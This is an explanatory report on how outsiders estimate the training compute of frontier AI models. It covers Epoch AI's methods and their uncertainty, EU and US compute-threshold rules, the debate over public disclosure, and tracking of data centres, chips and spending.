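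If the model used an equal seventh of the site, its training would take 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The higher figure is probably too high, since xAI was still expanding the site in 2026. A reasonable estimate would be about 10^27 FLOP, with Epoch AI's middle label, Likely, at best. But the range runs from slightly less than Grok 4's training compute to six times that amount, so it can't show whether the model set a record.

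The calculation also relied on Musk's statement about the two months. Most estimates for closed models depend on some such disclosure, as with Grok 3, or on a leak, as with GPT-4. Benchmark imputation does not require either, but it does require other developers to publish the compute of comparable models. It is also unsuitable for reasoning models, and most leading models are now reasoning models.

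Every point on Stanford HAI's chart comes from Epoch AI, so the chart is less independent than it appears. The latest American model labelled on it is Grok 4. When companies don't disclose figures, estimation works better for a company's total computing power than for the training compute of a single model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers total computing power for five developers.

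### Dependence on Epoch AI

The less a developer publishes, the more work an estimate takes. Epoch AI can copy the figure for IBM's model from a report, but its staff had to estimate GPT-4.5's from indirect evidence about the chips and the training dates. They also have to decide which developers to examine closely. When Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP, it reviewed every recent release from seven companies known to have enough chips, a group that did not include Anthropic, and checked other developers only briefly.

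AI systems can't yet take over this work. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six AI models had attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch AI's work, such as drafting short research articles. They concluded that AI could not yet automate Epoch AI's work. In November, Epoch AI reported that it had tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its work, and that none met its standard for an employee. In the Transparency Index, the AI agent found more information than the human researchers overall, but it did poorly on the group of indicators that includes compute. In that group, it found at most one item per company that the researchers had not, and it missed up to eight that they had found. Wan and colleagues think this is because finding such facts usually requires closely reading a few long documents.

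Epoch AI relies on donors, but it also sells research and model evaluations to companies, nonprofits and governments, and it advertises on its dashboard that leaders at OpenAI and DeepMind trust its work. A developer could therefore be a customer of the organization that estimates its training compute. There is no sign that this has affected any figure. Epoch AI publishes a list of its funders and its principles on independence. Outsiders can use the notes in its database to check the arithmetic for many models, but they can less easily check a decision to leave a figure blank.

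Epoch AI seems unlikely to close soon, since it was hiring in October 2026 and updated the database in late November. A more immediate risk is that it will maintain the database but put less effort into estimates for closed models, because the evidence is poor. Half of its ten recent items are about chips or data centres, and none estimates a model's training compute. If it stopped making such estimates altogether, Stanford HAI would lose its source for these charts, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative would have to turn to other experts to settle its question about 10^27 FLOP.

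Epoch AI in turn depends on sources that others control. Its main page still names Papers With Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and benchmark results. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. The shutdown makes it harder to find academic models that set benchmark records, but hardly affects the search for frontier models, which their developers announce publicly. The weekly search for new models uses Google's search service, so Epoch AI would need a replacement if Google withdrew access.

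The open licence and downloadable file give some protection, since anyone may correct the database and publish a new version. If Epoch AI closed, its existing estimates would survive in other people's copies, along with the notes explaining many of them. But the licence doesn't oblige anyone to keep adding models, and a successor would need its own staff, money and contacts. The licence also doesn't give access to information that developers never published, so a successor would have the same trouble as Epoch AI in estimating GPT-6's training compute.

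## Can the law make developers disclose training compute?

EU law requires developers of the largest models to calculate their training compute and report it to the European Commission, which keeps the figure confidential. No law in the EU or the United States appears to require them to publish it. American state laws use training compute to define which developers they cover, but don't require those developers to report the figure.

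### What developers must tell the European Commission

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP also poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks.

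Developers calculate their own training compute. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that a model will pass it. Because they allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before pre-training starts, so the first figure it receives may be planned rather than measured compute. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe the method.

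The Act also requires developers to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the computational resources used in training, the training time and the energy consumption (Annex XI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). They must give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. This duty also covers models below 10^25 FLOP, but free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

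The public sees neither document. The Commission has to protect trade secrets in the information it collects, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends this protection to proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can ask companies which parts of a decision they consider confidential, so even a published decision about a missing notification might leave out the compute figure.

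The Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. A list would help with the models that Epoch AI could not place above or below 10^25 FLOP. It would be an imperfect guide to compute, though, because the Commission can add a model for reasons other than compute, and a developer can get a model removed by showing that it is less capable than the most advanced ones.

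The Act's definition excludes unreleased models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping. *When "unreleased AI models" enter the law's field of view*, an article from the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), argues that this leaves a gap for powerful models still in internal testing. The Commission's guidelines narrow the gap by treating a model as released if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a product or service. A very large model used only for research could still fall outside the rules.

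### How the Commission counts

Developers can either count operations or use the hardware method. All operations count equally, whatever the number format. The estimate must be, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. This margin is much narrower than the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for its Confident label, but it still matters near the threshold. A developer that estimates 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP has no duty to notify, even though the true figure could be as high as 1.3 × 10^25.

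The guidelines give the 6ND rule only for large dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For other designs, the developer multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

The European Commission is more explicit than Epoch AI about what to include:

| Counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold | Does not have to count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and safety tests |
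| Writing private synthetic data, including text the developer discards | Writing synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training any existing weights that the developer builds into the model | Training a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from |
| Other work that directly improves the model | Failed experiments, and research that only taught the staff something |
| | Training the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning |
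| | Repeating calculations to save memory |

The rule on synthetic data can change a total dramatically. Suppose that a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion to train a model with 30 billion active parameters. The training itself takes only 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but writing the text takes:

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP

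The small model's total is then 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 45 times the compute of its training run and close to the threshold. If the developer made the 10 trillion tokens public, the total would fall to 1.8 × 10^23. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell from other public text. The reason is practical, but the exception means that two identical models can have very different legal totals.

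The guidelines don't mention the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, but the general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities would seem to cover them. Reflection would need to determine whether the attempts count for Beam, because including them could take the model's total above 10^25 FLOP.

Because repeated calculations are excluded, a developer using the hardware method can overstate its compute by mistakenly using hardware utilization. The true figure can be 25% below the reported one, which can account for most of the permitted error.

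### When another company modifies the model

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is large. The usual test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company that fine-tuned it with 10^23 FLOP would be far below the limit, even though Epoch AI would include all of Meta's training compute in its figure for the fine-tuned model.

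If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A developer's secrecy can therefore put legal duties on companies that modify its model. If a developer released the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP without disclosing the figure, the limit for modifying it would be 50 times lower than if the figure were public. A credible outside estimate might restore the higher limit, so Epoch AI's figures could affect who has legal duties.

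However, the Commission treats everything that the original developer builds on one large pre-training run as the same model. Grok 3 and Grok 4, which share a base, would apparently count as one model whose compute total grows with further training, whereas Epoch AI records them separately. Anyone comparing an official list with Epoch AI's database would have to match entries by pre-training run.

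### Enforcement so far

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the EU market before August 2025. Grok 4, which had the largest training run Epoch AI has named, falls into this group if xAI offered it in the EU when it launched in July 2025.

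Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. Huxiu reports that more than 30 companies received requests but the Commission did not publish the full list. In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced". Cornelißen (2026) reports in the German-language *EU threatens AI providers with model recall* that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

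Checking a developer's figure takes expertise and access. The Commission can request a model's weights and source code, which would reveal the number of parameters, but it would need training records to find the number of training tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, examines how to measure training compute and how to verify both declared and undeclared runs. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI co-wrote it. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the unit that evaluates models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, describes criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

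The Commission also opened a whistleblower channel in August, as Gao (2026) reports in the Chinese-language *EU AI supervision enters the "substantive enforcement" phase*. An employee's tip about an undeclared training run may be more useful than any calculation.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's marked-up text shows no changes to the notification duty.

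The 10^25 FLOP threshold may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models would soon pass the threshold. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a new threshold since. A higher threshold would focus the rules on the most advanced models, but the Commission would receive fewer compute figures automatically and would have to request the rest.

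### The United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the order calculated a model's training compute by adding its pre-training and post-training compute.

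The order required developers to report on training plans, security, ownership of the weights and safety tests. It did not expressly require them to report total training compute, although a report would have shown that a model was above the threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and total computing power. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

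No federal law has replaced the order. Members of Congress proposed several bills on frontier AI in 2026, but none had become law by early December. Leading companies also made commitments to the White House that year, but these were voluntary. Neither the bills nor the commitments give the public a right to a developer's compute figure.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other major changes. The law does not mention synthetic data, so the same model could have a higher total under EU rules than under California's. Developers must publish a report when they release a model above the threshold, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish their approach to catastrophic risks. The report must cover topics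 such as the model's intended uses, but it does not have to include training compute.

An SB 53 report can still give outsiders a clue about a model's training compute. If a developer states that it published the report because the law required it, training the model must have used more than 10^26 operations. The report gives no such clue if the developer publishes the same kind of report for all its models, as many already do.

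New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators first passed covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, as well as some cheaper models distilled from them. Hochul and the legislature then agreed to bring the act closer to California's law. Like that law, it appears to use compute only to decide who is covered. Huxiu reports that a new Illinois law applies from the development stage, but that the main disclosure duties in these state laws begin at deployment.

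| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Who must receive the number | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | 10^25 | European Commission | No |
| EU documentation | about 10^23 | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 | Nobody, expressly | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Nobody | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Apparently nobody | No |

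In every case the developer does the calculation.

### Should the figure be public?

Developers that sell in the EU already have to calculate their training compute, so publishing the figure would take them almost no extra work. The dispute over disclosure is about what would happen once others had it.

Publication would let outsiders check whether regulators apply the thresholds fairly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) lists among the advantages of training compute that it can be estimated before training and verified afterwards. For a closed model, however, only someone with access to the developer's records can do this well. Anyone can work out roughly where Beam stands relative to the EU threshold because Reflection published the details, but a more secretive developer with a model of the same size avoids this scrutiny. Outsiders could also check published figures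 against data on chips, electricity and prices, and forecasters would no longer have to base trends on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Companies object that a model's total training compute is a trade secret. Under EU law, a trade secret must have commercial value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. The total has some value to a rival. But the objection is weaker when an executive has already announced how many times more compute a new model used than the last one, and it also weakens as the model ages.

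The security objection is that publishing a very large compute figure would help thieves identify the most valuable weights and show rival governments how much computing power they need. Thieves can already identify the leading models from their test scores, so publication would help them little. The concern about rival governments is more serious for a new kind of training run whose scale no outsider has guessed, although the total alone would not show a rival how to build the model.

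Critics also argue that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Epoch AI points out that different uses of compute do not contribute equally to a model's capabilities, and that regulators often fail to count distillation, synthetic data and reward models. This is a good argument against basing a law on compute alone, but a weaker one against disclosure, since researchers need reliable figures to find out how well compute predicts capability.

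A breakdown of training compute would be more useful than a total because readers could add up the items that matter for their purpose. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends itemized reports that cover all the compute a project used, except for freely available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. It argues that the rules favoured by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would leave loopholes because they count only end-to-end training and exclude discarded branches of a run. In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Forum supports clear standards for measuring and reporting, and agrees with the Commission that all operations should count equally. However, an itemized report would reveal more than a total, including how a developer divides its compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

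### Partial disclosure

Reporting ranges instead of exact figures would protect most of the information's commercial value. If each range covered half an order of magnitude, such as 10^26 to 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, an estimate at its geometric middle would be wrong by a factor of 1.8 at most. By comparison, Epoch AI's "Speculative" label allows estimates to be wrong by a factor of 31. The top range would need an upper limit, unlike the top range in the EU's public summaries of training data.

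Delayed disclosure would help forecasters more than people who want to check a new model's legal status. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a frontier run disclosed after 12 months would have used about a fifth as much compute as the largest current run. Rivals would learn little about the developer's next model, but analysts could still correct their trend lines every year.

Aggregate statistics would hide individual models' compute only if each group included enough developers. If the Commission published the combined compute of two developers, each could subtract its own to learn the other's. Publishing the number of models in each compute range would be safer. Even a yearly count of models above 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP would show whether the largest runs had really stopped growing after Grok 4, at least among models covered by the EU's rules.

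The Commission should already hold many of the figures it would need for such a count. It would have to decide whether a range or a count reveals a trade secret, and companies might challenge the decision in court. One precedent for a compromise is *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, discussed in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026). In that case, the EU's highest court held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to an authority or court, which then decides how much to disclose. Another is a 2024 competition case, described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court required disclosure to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". A delayed count by range would probably pass that test more easily than the exact compute of a newly released model.

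## What can be tracked instead?

Developers can keep a model's size secret, but the buildings, chips, electricity and money used to train it are harder to hide. Epoch AI publishes estimates of all four. These estimates cover whole sites or companies, and a company uses its chips for much more than one training run, so they can only indicate the maximum possible size of a run.

### Data centres

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for this database explains that staff recognize an AI data centre from above by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land. They then confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

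Cooling equipment is a good guide to a site's size because chips turn the electricity they use into heat. Staff count and measure the fans, then use the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the site gives an estimate of 212 megawatts.

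Staff next subtract an allowance for heat from other equipment to get the power available for computing. They also work out which chips the owner probably installed. With 100 megawatts, a site could run about 69,000 H100s. If it used Nvidia's newer GB200s, it would have fewer chips but about 121,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the rated computing power of that many H100s. A wrong guess about the chip generation can therefore change the result by a factor of 1.8.

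Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In its own checks, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but staff had tuned the model on those same values, so it may be less accurate at new sites. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. Staff once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for its size, because they mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers.

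On 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Its coverage is best for large American sites. It lacks many sites under 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of chips.

### Chips and their owners

Sales figures include the chips in buildings that nobody has spotted. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by dividing the company's revenue from them by their average price. At about $28,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's range for 2024, $1 billion of revenue means roughly 35,000 chips.

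Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next one by October 2025, not counting China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors partly cancel out, so the model's estimate of total computing power was only about 7% too low.

Estimates for other chips are less certain. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and buys it through Broadcom, so Epoch AI has to estimate Google's spending from Broadcom's results, and the chip's price from production costs and profit margins. Epoch AI is least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. Most of the intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the estimate.

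Chips also take time to install. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of them were running by then, and if it takes six months, only 12 million.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half among those customers using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's investment spending. It doesn't model chips smuggled into China. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

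### How many chips do the leading developers use?

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of the computing power that five developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 |
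| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.3 |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of its chips were at two sites in Memphis, which Epoch AI had tracked by satellite and SpaceX had described in public statements. The main uncertainty was how much of one extension was running by the end of the year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.

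OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from this capacity by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales. It allowed a 10% chance that the capacity figures include cooling and other overheads, in which case OpenAI had fewer chips. As a check, it estimated the number of chips from OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025. This gave 1.64 million chips, very close to the estimate from power. For 2024, the estimate from spending was about a third higher than the estimate from power.

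The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, but OpenAI is a rival and not a neutral source. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for its chips. One large Amazon site in Indiana, apparently built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which makes a total above one million for Anthropic plausible.

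For Google DeepMind and Meta, the difficulty is estimating how much of the parent company's computing capacity goes to the frontier laboratory. Google had an estimated 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation, but some served outside cloud customers and others ran search, advertising and other products. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share at 32% to 67%. Meta also uses many chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assumes that the frontier laboratory's share of Meta's own chips is 33% to 80%, and calls this assumption "pretty rough". More satellite images would not help much with either company, because they don't show which team is using a building.

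### What securities filings add

Anthropic published its prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that computing cost the company $5.6 billion in the second quarter. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) gives a cost of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Outsiders had previously relied on press reports for this kind of breakdown.

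Spending is still hard to convert into a number of chips because prices vary so much. Epoch AI assumed that Meta paid $1.20 to $1.50 per hour for each H100-equivalent it rented at the end of 2025. Google later agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI takes to be about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That works out at $4.50 per hour for each H100-equivalent, at least three times the rate assumed for Meta.

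Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 shows how much the assumed hourly price matters. The Chinese-language TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) puts it at $9.9 billion, including $5 billion for short-term computing at much higher prices than under multi-year contracts. The full $9.9 billion would pay for 3.0 million H100-equivalents throughout the quarter at $1.50 an hour each, but only 1.0 million at $4.50. If the short-term part cost $4.50 and the rest $1.50, the total would be about 2.0 million. That is probably somewhat too high, since the bill also covers other infrastructure.

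The same problem affects growth rates. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in that one quarter. Some of the latest increase came from higher prices rather than more chips.

Investment in property and equipment, which analysts often use to track AI spending, is even less informative for a company that rents. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares Anthropic's investment in the first half of 2026 with the leases it had signed but not yet started at the end of June. The leases were worth more than 600 times as much.

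### What this says about a single run

The hardware formula turns a number of chips into a limit on training compute. Suppose OpenAI used 20% of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, at 40% utilization and with 16-bit numbers:

348,000 chips × (100 × 86,400) seconds × (989 × 10^12) FLOP/s × 0.40 = 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

The result depends mostly on the share of the chips and the number format:

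| Share of OpenAI's chips | 16-bit numbers (FLOP) | 8-bit numbers (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 20% | 1.2 × 10^27 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 100% | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 |

Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, so the right-hand column may be more accurate. The uncertainty in the number of chips matters less. With 20% of the chips and 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI's chip count gives 0.9 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

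Earlier training runs give some idea of what share of its computing power a company might realistically use for one run. xAI's first cluster, built for Grok 3, had 100,000 H100s, about half of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates the company had at the end of 2024. OpenAI used perhaps 63,000 chips for GPT-4.5, the middle of Epoch AI's range, which is about a third of what it probably had in mid-2024. Meta used 32,000 H100s for Llama 4 Behemoth, about an eighth of its frontier laboratory's total. If OpenAI used between an eighth and a half of the chips it had at the end of 2025, a 100-day run with 16-bit numbers would come to roughly 0.7 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

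OpenAI's budget points to a similar figure. About half of its computing in 2025 went to research and development. If final training runs took a tenth of that, as they did in 2024, they used about 5% of the company's computing over the year. That equals 18% of its chips running for 100 days, but it covers all the models OpenAI trained that year.

None of this can be tied to a specific model. OpenAI could have used the same chips for one run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, four runs of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or no large run at all. A run could also exceed the upper limit if the developer trained for longer than 100 days or rented more chips.

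Data on computing capacity are better for ruling out large training runs than for confirming them, but they are becoming less useful for ruling out runs by the leading developers. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers. By Epoch AI's central estimates, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had that many at the end of 2024. A year later, all five developers did, even at the low ends of Epoch AI's intervals.

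The method doesn't help with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Reaching it in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, which need only 4 megawatts. A site that small would probably not be in Epoch AI's database, and thousands of companies could rent that many chips without building anything.

Buildings can be tracked before the models trained in them exist. Lee expects that by the end of 2027, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, a total of about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Forecasters can use such projections to judge how large future runs could be, but plans change, as when Microsoft paused construction of the site's second phase in January 2025.

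### What is lost without figures for individual models

Estimates of algorithmic progress would be affected most. Researchers measure this progress by comparing how much training compute different models needed to reach the same performance. Suppose a model from 2024 needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain score, and one from 2026 needed 10^24. Training methods would have become ten times as efficient in two years, or about 3.2 times as efficient each year. If the second figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from no progress to a tenfold improvement each year.

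A company's total compute can't fill this gap because its chips support many models and experiments at once. Forecasts that use algorithmic progress as an input, including Epoch AI's limit on the length of training runs, would therefore have to rely on older rates of progress or on rates from open models. It would also remain hard to tell whether an unexpected jump in performance, like Claude Mythos Preview's, came from a larger training run, which competitors can match by buying more chips, or from a new method they may not know.

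Growth in the computing power of a developer's chips can be tracked instead of growth in its training runs, but the two may not stay in step. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, or 4.1 times a year, and You noted that this roughly matched the trend for frontier training runs. But if Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI moved to a smaller run in a year when its computing power more than quadrupled.

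Other measures of capacity grow at different rates. The largest single data centre has doubled in capacity every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, gives 2.5 times a year for the chips sold each quarter. A forecaster who replaced the training trend with one of these measures would get very different answers depending on the choice. Over three years, growth of 2.5 times a year multiplies capacity by 16, while growth of 4.1 times a year multiplies it by 69.

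### Measuring capability instead

Forecasters who mainly want to predict AI capabilities could track benchmark scores directly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which lets Epoch AI compare very weak models with very strong ones. No single benchmark could cover that range, because the weakest models would score near 0% and the strongest near 100%.

An index like this can use the same S-shaped curve as benchmark imputation, with an abstract capability score in place of training compute. A benchmark's difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 73% and one with a capability of 160 scores 95%. Fitting all the curves together allows comparisons between two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other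 models link their benchmarks.

The main advantage of an index is that outsiders can score any model they can access, even if its developer discloses nothing about its training. An index is probably already a better starting point than training compute for forecasting capabilities, because compute has become a weaker guide to performance since reasoning models appeared.

A capability index measures the result of training rather than what went into it. The same score can come from a larger run, better data, more reinforcement learning or more computation while the model works on its answer. This matters when a forecaster extends the trend, because the index doesn't show which of these produced the gains. If the gains came mainly from spending that tripled every year, they should slow down when developers run out of money or chips. If they came from better methods, they could continue on the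 same budget.

The index also has no known physical limit to check a projection against, whereas a forecast of training compute can be rejected if it would need more electricity than the world produces. Developers may also train their models for well-known tests, and new benchmarks have to replace those that the best models have nearly mastered.

A capability index can't replace a compute threshold in law, because developers can calculate training compute before a run starts but can't measure capabilities until there is a model to test. Forecasters would do better to use both an index to track the trend in capabilities and data on chips, power and spending to judge how long the trend can last.

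### Could outsiders lose these sources too?

Data on the world's total chips and data centres will probably remain available, because chip makers report their revenue and large buildings are visible from space. It would be much easier to lose track of which developer uses which chips. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its power capacity over several years, and it could stop. Epoch AI would then have to rely on spending data, which produced a noticeably different estimate for 2024.

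Listed companies have to keep publishing accounts, so information about Anthropic's and SpaceX's spending should remain available. But accounts don't have to show how many chips a particular team uses. Alphabet and Meta have been public for years, yet the estimates for their laboratories are the least certain of the five. SpaceX's filing combines cloud computing with other infrastructure in one line, so Epoch AI could only put rough bounds on how many chips the company rented.

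Renting also makes chip ownership a weaker guide to how much compute a developer has. SpaceX's Memphis sites were once the best guide to a single developer's chips, but in 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic, Google and Reflection. To estimate what SpaceXAI has left, Epoch AI now has to know the terms of those deals, and companies often keep such terms secret.

Epoch AI can't count custom chips as accurately as Nvidia's, and custom chips will make up a larger share of the total as more developers use TPUs and Trainium chips. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

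Epoch AI buys detailed satellite images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, which could raise their prices or restrict sales. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show cleared land and new buildings, but they are too coarse to count cooling fans. Some building designs are hard to measure even with detailed images. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

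Permits can fill some of these gaps, but many local governments don't put them online. Permits are also becoming harder to interpret, because backup generators used to indicate a site's full power but now cover only part of it at many of the largest new sites.

Some information may remain available only to those who pay for it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its data centre model to companies and doesn't publish it. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates for chip prices and for the share of computing that Google and Meta give to their laboratories. Epoch AI publishes its methods but, according to the Federation, doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images, so another group would need time to learn to do it.
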